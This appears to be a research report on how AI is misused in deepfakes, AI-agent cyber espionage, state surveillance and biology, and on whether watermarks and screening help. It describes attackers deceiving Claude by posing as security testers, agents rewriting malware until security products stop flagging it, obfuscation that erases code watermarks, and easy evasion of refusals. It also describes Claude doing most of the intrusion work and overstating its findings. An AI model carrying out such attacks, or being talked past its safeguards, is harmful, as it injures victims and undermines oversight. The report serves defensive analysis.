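In the first days of the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). In the United States, a bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced in June would require consent more widely. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

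Removal duties apply only after an image is posted, and they require the victim to act first. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate picture and any known identical copies. At the Center's estimated average of 190 a minute, Grok would have posted almost 550,000 more sexualized images in that time. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process, so the duty came too late for the women targeted in January. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children that the Center had identified were still on X. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses even after X had removed the posts.

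The legal consequences are mostly undecided. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12, the day Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation. Ofcom (2026) issued an update in October, and the European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, according to Vergnolle. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California has refused to pause the women's proposed class action or move it to Texas.

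On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X. The company replied that X and Grok prohibit such images and that users deliberately got around the safeguards, but AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough in its sample. The states are suing under consumer protection law and allege that the companies deceived people about Grok's safeguards. Neither state has to show that anyone mistook one of Grok's pictures for a photograph.

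## Computer intrusion and state surveillance

The victim of a computer network break-in usually sees nothing, unlike the women targeted with Grok, who could see the pictures. A mail server accepts a stolen password whether a person or an AI agent enters it, and either can exploit a flaw they find in unpatched software. AI agents now do much of the work of finding such flaws and breaking in.

### Two espionage campaigns

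In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that only a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

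The operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Humans also decided when to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

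Anthropic based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to its own service. The estimate would miss any work the operators did without Claude, so Claude's true share of the work may be lower. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

The second campaign appears in Anthropic's September 2026 report. At least one of its operators spoke Russian, and Anthropic's findings are consistent with public reporting that links the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The campaign targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defense companies. Some of these appeared only in the operators' plans. The operators copied email from at least eight organizations, stole the complete development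 kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

### Who is deceived at each stage

| Stage | Chinese campaign, 2025 | Russian-linked campaign | What the victim doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Claude mapped several targets' systems at once | AI examined email and remote-access systems and built target lists | That someone is examining their systems |
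| Entry | Claude found and exploited software flaws, with human approval | AI ran much of the phishing | In phishing, who sent the message |
| Theft | Claude copied data and ranked it by intelligence value | AI copied and sorted hundreds of gigabytes | That someone is taking their data |
| Upkeep | Claude created a hidden account and kept notes for other teams | AI rebuilt malware when security software recognized it | That the intruder is still there |

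No entry in the last column is about AI. At most stages, nobody outside the group reads or judges the AI's output. The spies who read Claude's summaries of stolen files knew Claude had written them.

Phishing is the main exception, because it works by deceiving a person. The Russian-linked group built a phishing platform that imitated government organizations, and had AI register web addresses, send the emails and watch for victims who responded. Someone who falls for such an email is wrong about who sent it and what following its instructions will do, so checking the sender would help more than labeling the email as AI-generated, as with cloned voices.

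Intruders also hide their presence. The Russian-linked group took over WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that the owners wouldn't notice anyone else reading their messages. A ministry would gain much more from learning that an intruder is in its network than from also learning that the intruder uses Claude.

Hiding an intrusion is easy to confuse with hiding the use of AI, because a mark on everything an AI agent does could reveal an intruder. In a company with no AI agents of its own, any marked activity would be suspicious. But the mark would serve there only to detect unauthorized access, and it would become less useful once the company's own programmers started using agents.

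The Chinese group deceived Claude by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defenses. This lie hid the purpose of the work, not the use of AI.

### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture than two campaigns can. It analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorts the activity using ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques. An account can fall into more than one category, and the median account used Claude for 16 different techniques.

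The most common use was developing attack capabilities, which 574 of the 832 accounts (69%) did with Claude, including 560 that worked on malware. About 65% used it to disguise files or code, and 56% to collect data from compromised computers. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to spread from one system to others inside a network (lateral movement).

Social engineering (tricking people) is harder to measure from this study. Guru and colleagues' written analysis gives no overall share for phishing. Phishing wasn't among the four most common techniques, so it appeared in at most 54.9% of accounts, the share for the fourth. It also fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year, while searching for user accounts inside compromised systems rose by 8.9%. If that continues, hackers will use AI more for work that no victim reads.

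Targeted phishing was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts, so deceiving people did not distinguish the most dangerous accounts either. Lateral movement was the strongest sign of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

About 84% of the accounts in the study used Claude for some kind of defense evasion, the largest category of activity. But this isn't good evidence for Aaronson's claim, because these hackers were hiding malicious code from security software. That software blocks programs because of what they do or resemble, not because an AI wrote them.

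These figures describe hackers who used Claude, not all AI misuse. A study of cyber activity would leave out the dating-app studio, for example. The sample also included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify. Some of these hackers may have written their phishing emails with another company's model.

### What defenders gain from knowing

Knowing that an intruder used AI could help defenders work out who is responsible, how fast the attack will move and how to respond. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable clue. Its September report describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who gained internal access to at least 14 organizations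 while targeting European political parties, media and think tanks, a campaign that a few years ago might have led investigators to suspect a government.

AI also weakens smaller clues about an intruder's origin. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an attack in which the malicious code contained comments in Serbian. They think the comments probably indicate where the intruder came from, but they also think a language model wrote the code. A model can write comments in Serbian for anyone who asks, so the language is weaker evidence than it would be in code typed by a person.

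Knowing which AI account an intruder used can even lead investigators to the wrong person. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to connect to an AI service, so the requests seemed to come from the keys' owners, who also paid for them.

Knowing that AI runs an attack is more useful for judging how dangerous the attack is. MITRE, the organization that maintains ATT&CK, files nearly every step of the 2025 Chinese campaign under categories that apply equally to human intruders, such as scanning and account discovery. Guru and colleagues argue that these categories miss what made the campaign unusual. The group behind it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but got the maximum risk score because its software had Claude carry out one step after another with little supervision.

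Defenders who expect an AI agent can also prepare for its speed. Brucato and Clark describe an intruder who went from stolen credentials to administrator-level access in eight minutes. A security team that needs half an hour to read an alert would respond too late, so its software should be able to lock accounts automatically. But defenders can see that an attack is fast without knowing that AI is involved. Brucato and Clark inferred the use of AI partly from the intruder's speed.

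They had other evidence too. The intruder tried account numbers that didn't belong to the victim, including one with the digits 1 to 9 in order, and used code that referred to a nonexistent Anthropic software repository. These looked like a language model's inventions. The intruder even named one login session "claude-session", which is hardly the behavior of someone who needs to hide AI use. (The name might also refer to the victim's Claude models, which the intruder was using without permission.)

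The measures Brucato and Clark recommend would work just as well against a human intruder. They advise companies to give each account only the permissions it needs, keep sensitive files out of public storage and watch for unusual activity.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar case. Criminals were planning to use a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool to attack many of its users. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit the flaw. The attack code was full of textbook-style explanatory comments and included an invented severity score for the flaw. In response, Google worked with the tool's developers, as it would have needed to if a person had written the code.

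Defenders can respond differently when an attack depends on a live connection to an AI company. Google found that PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sent descriptions of the phone's screen to Gemini and received instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. This is the best example here of knowledge about AI use leading directly to a defense, but that knowledge came from analyzing the program, not from a watermark. The program's makers had prepared for such a shutdown by making it possible to replace the Gemini key remotely.

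A victim who recognizes the model behind an attack could tell the company that runs it, which may then find other victims. In the 2025 campaign, however, Anthropic itself noticed that its service was being used for the attacks, spent ten days working out their extent, and notified affected organizations.

### Surveillance by a willing user

When a state uses AI for surveillance, the officials who read the results know that AI produced them, and the people under surveillance usually don't see the results. Anthropic's September report describes several Chinese operations of this kind. One monitored religious groups and compiled files on Catholic cardinals, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan exiles and members of Falun Gong. The files listed each target's ties to China, any scandals, and anything officials could use as leverage. A single office produced thousands of investigations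 a month, which once took many teams of analysts.

In another operation, a local state security bureau used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. It also asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau wrote a manual of its methods, which included a prompt for making Claude act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. A third operation, probably run by a contractor, turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials and scored each article for political sensitivity.

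Nobody in these offices was mistaken about the use of AI. If each report had been labeled "written by Claude", the officials could have used it the same way. They might have checked it more carefully for errors, which would have made the surveillance more accurate.

Many people have been safe from close attention because a state couldn't afford to have someone read everything they posted. AI removes much of that protection, and dissidents who were told that a state was using it might be more careful about what they write. But they might also stop speaking in public, which would suit the state, so disclosure could add to the harm.

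A separate Chinese operation did depend partly on deceiving people about who was writing. Its operator wanted information about Uyghur units in the new Syrian army and offered to pay people who might have access to them. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. If the recipients had known about the AI, they would have realized that the writer might not speak their language, and they would have had good reason to ask who was really offering the money. Some might have taken it anyway. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, which an AI label wouldn't have revealed.

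Iranian units used Claude to help build surveillance software, including a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks and was disguised as a prayer-times tool. The disguise hid what the extension did, and would have worked equally well if the extension's description had said that AI wrote the code.

The largest system in the report is in Mali. A single user, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a platform built for the state intelligence service. It covers all three national mobile networks and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can identify people by voice after they change SIM cards. It also flags people who use encryption or VPNs, and an AI model can write an intelligence file on any phone number.

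Malian law requires a court order before the authorities can obtain certain records. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the platform that writes the files. Publicity might help a lawyer or a journalist challenge the system, but the important fact would be the missing warrant rather than the use of AI. The platform would collect the same calls even if Malians knew that Claude had written its software.

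Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's help with the design. The platform kept running because it uses AI models installed on the agency's own computers. A provider can disable malware that needs Gemini for every tap by cutting off its access, but it can't disable finished software that runs without the provider's models. To prevent the harm, Anthropic would have had to recognize the project while Claude was still building it.

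### Could marks in malicious code help?

*MCGMark* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark for tracing malicious code to the account that generated it. The watermark is a 24-bit code that is not stored in comments or variable names, which are easy to change. Twenty-four bits can distinguish at most about 16.8 million users, and fewer in practice because some bits are needed to correct errors.

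They tested it by asking three open models for 406 kinds of malicious program in Python. Within a limit of 400 tokens, the models included the whole mark about 85% of the time. The mark also survived 1,147 of 1,200 small edits of the kind a hacker with little programming skill might make. But generating the code took about 7 to 10 times as long, which would be a serious drawback for a commercial service.

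Watermarks in code are more vulnerable to stronger changes, since strict syntax already leaves the model few free choices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disappearing Ink*, found that detectors for three leading watermarks did barely better than chance after ordinary obfuscation, which makes a program harder to read without changing what it does. Malware authors already use obfuscation to get past security software, so they could destroy a watermark without knowing it was there.

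Researchers disagree about whether a watermark in code can survive rewriting by another AI model. *CLASP* (2025) describes a watermark based on the program's structure and reports that most of it could still be recovered after GPT-4o rewrote the code to remove it, though the assumed attacker didn't know exactly how the mark worked. *RoCoMark* (2026) argues that existing methods fail against such rewriting because they weren't trained on realistic examples of it. The findings may differ because the teams tested different watermarks and rewrites. In any case, a state hacking group could use an open-weight model that doesn't add a watermark.

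A watermark would probably not give security software a lasting way to recognize the malware rebuilt in the Russian-linked campaign. Security software often recognizes malware by features of its code, and the group's agents tested each version against security products and kept changing those features until the products no longer raised an alarm. If the same AI service wrote every version, its watermark might be the one feature that stayed the same. But if security products started checking for it, the agents would presumably keep rewriting the code until the watermark was gone.

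Security products also couldn't block all watermarked code, because honest programmers use the same models. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark neither prevents malicious code nor distinguishes it from harmless code. They watermark everything the model writes because harmless code can later become part of malware.

A mark is more promising for investigators who examine an attack afterward, because they have time and don't need to decide whether to let a program run. If they recover readable code with an intact mark, the AI company could identify the account and look for the attacker's other projects. If the attacker used a stolen API key, the mark would lead to the key's owner, who would at least learn of the theft. A mark would help investigators less with an attack like the 2025 Chinese campaign, which relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that people had written before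 Claude was involved.

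## Biological misuse

Like the bomb-making instructions that Aaronson mentioned to Filan, advice on making a biological weapon works whether or not anyone knows that AI wrote it. It could also contribute to far more deaths than those instructions could. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence before.

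### Five research projects

The users were working scientists. Anthropic withheld the names of their institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm.

Anthropic's safety filter blocked requests for help with a grant application that proposed altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, asking for help planning studies, analyzing data and writing up results. Another user had Claude draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. Two others worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported programs, mostly with stated medical aims.

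Anthropic could tell what help these people got more easily than why they wanted it. It inferred that the first project had gone beyond a proposal, because Claude later helped edit research materials from it. It judged that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help, because the filter had limited that person to the company's weakest models. But the same experiments could lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists themselves may not know which. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

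Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not consider its cases evidence that an attack using Claude is imminent.

These scientists hid their locations, and in some cases details of their work, from Anthropic. They had no need to hide their use of Claude from the people a weapon might hurt. The closest case to concealing AI use was the poxvirus application, whose reviewers may have thought a scientist wrote it. Reviewers who knew that AI wrote it might have rejected it, but not because the research was dangerous.

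### From intent to release

For a biological attack to happen, someone has to want to do it, make a workable plan, acquire the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, a would-be attacker has a 20% chance of making a workable plan, then a 10% chance of acquiring the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50% chance of releasing the result effectively. The overall chance is 1 in 2,000. If an AI adviser raises the chance of a workable plan to 80%, the overall chance rises to 1 in 500. If it also doubles the chance of success in the laboratory, the overall chance is 1 in 250. That is still small for any one person, but AI could also increase the number of people who try.

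AI help with a biological attack does not depend on hiding that AI was used. The attacker knows that the adviser is a machine and only wants the advice to be right. A company that sells DNA to the attacker may be wrong about who the customer is or what the order is for, and the victims may not know that anyone is planning an attack. But the plan would be just as dangerous if they all knew that a chatbot had written it, and the police would still need to find out who had asked for it.

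### How much AI helps novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety filters switched off, while the rest could use only the internet.

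Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Nine successes are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

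AI made a much bigger difference in a trial done entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The chatbots often did better alone than with a novice's help.

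AI's ability to supply knowledge but not manual skill now seems to explain only part of the difference between the two trials' results. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks of the AI group in the laboratory trial. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But many had also requested wrong materials. Only 29 went on to use a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the lab work may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. The chatbots had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

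Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't count on inexperience for protection. Automation may also reduce the skill a user needs. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and fix some breakdowns, and Turner notes that the study doesn't show that novices could use it for dangerous work.

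Both trials are already old by the standards of AI, and they leave out many of the steps needed for an attack. The laboratory volunteers picked their materials from an inventory in a fully equipped lab, so the trial didn't test whether they could have acquired the materials or the equipment themselves. They worked alone, and nobody attempted anything like a release. The trials also studied novices, whereas the users in Anthropic's cases were trained scientists, who may gain more from AI because they can spot its mistakes. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) separately reviews how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

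The trials, however, give unusually direct evidence on whether this misuse depends on hiding that AI was used. Everyone in the AI groups knew that the advice came from AI, so any benefit they got from it did not depend on concealment.

### The DNA company as a checkpoint

A provenance signal might still help at the acquisition stage. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies are better placed to act on a signal than almost anyone else in this report, because they receive the whole sequence, expect to check it and can wait before doing anything irreversible.

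Companies that screen DNA orders use software to compare each sequence with databases of known threats, and staff look into any worrying match. They also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. AI protein design makes the sequence check harder. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led study, found that AI-made variants of dangerous proteins could get past the screening software until its developers improved it. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that the improved software did well in further tests, but concluded that the field urgently needs other approaches too.

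Screening synthetic DNA orders used to be voluntary in the United States. A policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026, requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, though bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to them.

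The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking for a broader rule that would make screening and record keeping mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it. A letter from Senator Ossoff's office (2026) quotes the signers' warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that kept bad actors from biological weapons will erode. The rule would apply to DNA orders, so it would work even if the customer never used AI.

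### Marks in AI-designed proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and at many positions several amino acids would work about equally well. Design software can hide a watermark in those choices, much as a chatbot can hide one in its choice between "big" and "large". *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026), a proposal for marking DNA, draws on text watermarking and cites Aaronson's 2022 slides on watermarking GPT.

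*SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's watermarks for biology on September 30, 2026. Changing a protein's amino acids to mark it could ruin the protein. *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DeepMind tested marked designs against three target molecules in the laboratory, and that they attached to their targets as often and as strongly as unmarked designs.

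NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* (2026) explains that companies increasingly receive AI-designed sequences they can't confirm are safe. If only design tools with good safeguards add the watermark, its presence suggests that an unfamiliar sequence is probably harmless, so the company could spend its time on other orders. DeepMind does not propose treating the watermark as a warning. It matters which tool made the design, not whether AI was used, because a dangerous protein is just as dangerous when a person designs it.

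That plan depends on the developers of design tools adding a mark, and an attacker can choose a tool without one. DeepMind built a watermark into the parameters of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so everyone who runs that version gets marked output. But the watermark is in the predicted shape, not in the sequence a customer sends when ordering DNA.

The mark must also survive changes to the design. Scientists often adjust a protein after the software proposes it, and may rewrite its DNA to suit the organism that will produce it. Because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, rewriting can erase a mark that exists only in the DNA. *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) therefore proposes a second kind of mark, which carries over from the DNA to the protein. Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. DeepMind lists resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem,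 and experts quoted in Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* (2026) said that the AI technologies that add the marks can also remove them.

The absence of a mark would mean very little, because natural sequences, older designs and the output of most current tools don't have one. But marks could help a company decide what to check first. Suppose it gets 10,000 unfamiliar orders, 10 of them dangerous, and has time to examine 1,000 by hand. If it picks at random, it will find one dangerous order on average. If 6,000 of the harmless orders carry a mark but only one of the dangerous ones does, picking 1,000 at random from the unmarked orders would find slightly more than two on average.

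This advantage disappears if attackers adapt. Once they know that marked orders get less scrutiny, they have a reason to use a marking tool or forge its mark. If six of the ten dangerous orders carry a mark, the company lets those six through and again finds only one. (All these numbers are invented.) The mark is therefore only as reassuring as the safeguards in the tool that adds it, and a company would be unwise to skip its other checks because an order is marked.

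### Tracing an attack afterward

Investigators who recover a biological agent after an attack could take their time looking for a mark. A mark would show that someone had engineered the agent, which could matter a great deal if the outbreak had looked natural. It might also lead them to the design tool and even to the user. *FoldMark* (2024) describes a mark for protein structures that is meant to identify the user who generated them. The mark can carry 16 bits, which can distinguish at most 65,536 users.

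This would fail if the attacker used a natural pathogen or an unmarked tool. A virus also mutates as it spreads, so a mark might be easier to read in early samples than in later ones. As with stolen API keys, the mark could also lead to the wrong person. That mistake would be far more dangerous here, since a government might retaliate against an uninvolved country.

Purchase records may be more useful. If a supplier has kept its records for eight years, investigators can search them for the sequence and find out who bought it, whether or not AI designed it.

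The prospect of being traced could also deter attacks. An attacker who weighs the consequences will hold back if the expected harm from being identified exceeds the value they see in the attack. A government has a great deal to lose from being identified, while someone who expects to die in the attack or wants credit for it has little. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis along these lines, which concludes that defenders may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state program.

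A state can run its own AI models and make its own DNA, so it is the attacker least likely to leave a mark from a commercial tool or a purchase record. Marks would probably deter someone like a scientist who depends on commercial tools and has a career to lose. Tracing doesn't have to work every time to deter such people, as long as they can't be sure it will fail. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, applies similar reasoning to screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) argue that policies should preserve enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through.

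### Refusal, controlled access and screening

The main alternatives to a provenance signal act at different points and on different information:

| Measure | Stage | What the company can check | Who might get past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal by the AI model | Planning | The request | People whose requests look like ordinary science |
| Controlled access to AI tools | Planning and design | The user and their institution | People who use someone else's access |
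| Customer screening | Acquisition | The buyer and their reasons | Real scientists with a hidden purpose |
| Sequence screening | Acquisition | The DNA itself | Buyers of a threat that the software doesn't recognize |

Refusal works best when the request is clearly dangerous. Refusals limited the bird flu researcher to weak models, but Anthropic's filter let through most of the work on venoms and toxins. This was by design, because the company built the filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. Refusals were also easy to get around in 2025. In the computer trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

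Anthropic concludes that it can offer its most advanced biological capabilities safely only to users it has vetted. Vetting would address what the filter can't detect, but somebody has to decide whom to trust. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objects to leaving such decisions to companies. He told the Associated Press that doing so puts them in the position of making value judgments for society without democratic oversight (*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, WDBO, 2026).

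Controlled access also depends on outsiders being unable to make the tool themselves. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of whether AI agents can re-create such tools from limited published information. As agents get better at this, developers gain less by withholding a tool.

An advantage of screening at the DNA company is that buyers face the same checks whether they got the plan from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Its weakness is incomplete coverage, since even Sentinel Bio's 2030 goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers would leave some that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

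Screening also can't stop someone who gets dangerous material without ordering synthetic DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University on the November policy. She calls screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

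## What misusers hide from AI companies

Hackers and surveillance offices, like the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases, had little reason to hide their use of AI from the people their work might hurt. But many of them hid their identity or location from Anthropic. This suggests an alternative to Aaronson's claim. Perhaps most misusers hide who they are and what they are doing from the company that supplies the model. If so, that company's records would be a better place to look for misuse than the finished text or picture.

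### What the press noticed in 2023 and early 2024

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early count of real cases. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using keyword searches and a tool that monitors news sites, blogs and social media. After they removed duplicates, 191 cases remained. Two of the researchers read each report and noted the tactics and, where they could tell, the goal.

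One case can involve several tactics, so the 191 cases produced 249 entries. Attempts to sway public opinion account for 66 of these (27%), making money for 51 (20%), fraud for 45 (18%) and harassment for 16 (6%). Another 37 were research demonstrations, mostly attacks on AI systems themselves.

Marchal and colleagues did not record whether each harm depended on hiding that AI was used. The table below estimates this by applying the disclosure test to each tactic. It covers 210 entries, leaving out the research demonstrations and two other attacks on AI systems.

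| Tactic | Entries | Does the harm depend on hiding the AI? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonating a real person, except in parody | 49 | Mostly | A voice known to be synthetic no longer passes for the person |
| Inventing people | 29 | Mostly | A machine's opinion isn't a citizen's or an expert's |
| Fabricating evidence | 27 | Mostly | A synthetic picture doesn't show that something happened |
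| Mass production | 32 | Partly | Fake comments must look human, but junk websites can earn advertising money anyway |
| Altering someone's likeness | 19 | Partly | A fake news photo must look real, but a campaign poster need not |
| Sexual images of adults or children | 31 | Mostly not | Much of the harm survives a label |
| Copying protected works and brands | 14 | Mostly not | The copying does the damage, or buyers are wrong about the brand |
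| Tailoring messages to a target | 5 | Mostly not | A phishing email works because of its false sender |
| Parody | 4 | No | The joke doesn't need anyone to be fooled |

By this estimate, half of the entries depend mostly on hiding the AI, and another quarter depend on it partly. Aaronson's "most" is therefore fairly accurate for the misuse that made the news in that period. Some of the classifications are debatable. In February 2024, for example, activists lobbied Congress with AI versions of the voices of people killed in school shootings, and the listeners presumably knew that the speakers were dead. Moving a few such entries would change little, but moving all of the mass production into the "mostly" group would raise that group's share from 50% to 65%.

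A bigger problem is that journalists mainly find misuse the public can see, and hiding the AI can matter only when somebody sees the result. Cyberattacks account for just three entries, and the goals include neither state surveillance nor biological weapons. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the press probably underreports covert misuse. Their cases also predate AI agents doing much of the work in computer break-ins, so the count is best treated as a record of past misuse.

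Newer counts are larger but don't settle the question. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents by hand and found malicious use in 198 and "undisclosed or unwelcome use" in 80. The second category covers AI use where others expect human skill or effort, as in the student essay. Li and colleagues suspect that such cases are far more common than reported, because people who successfully hide their use of AI at school or work don't make the news. The press therefore misses hidden AI use as well as misuse that nobody sees.

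Many of these incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held 1,366 incidents in March 2026 (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 57% of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, compared with 35% of the whole collection. It also finds that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches hundreds of millions of news records for incidents and labels each one by cause, intent, timing, severity and subject, but not by whether anyone hid that AI was used.

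### What 36 operations hid, and from whom

Anthropic's September 2026 report is detailed enough for such a count. It describes 36 operations, including several that worked on conventional weapons, as well as attempts by rival companies to copy Claude.

In the table, "yes" means Anthropic describes a lie, disguise or other arrangement that kept the fact from the audience or from Anthropic. Publishing Claude's text under a human name counts as hiding the use of AI, but simply not mentioning AI doesn't. The audience is anyone outside the operation who received its messages, publications or software. The sponsor is whoever was behind the work, so a phishing email with a false sender counts as hiding the sponsor.

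"Doubtful" means that Anthropic implies concealment without describing it, or reports it only for part of a case or for a group of cases as a whole. It also covers disguises that the operators may never have used. Anthropic doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran, so users there count as doubtful if the report doesn't explain how they got access. A dash means that Anthropic describes no such concealment.

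| Kind | Operation | AI use, from the audience | Sponsor, from the audience | Identity or location, from Anthropic | Purpose, from Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion | Russian-linked espionage | – | Yes | Doubtful | – |
| Intrusion | ShinyHunters data thefts | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Intrusion | Chinese search for software flaws | – | – | Doubtful | – |
| Intrusion | Thefts from hotel-booking and AI companies | – | Yes | Yes | – |
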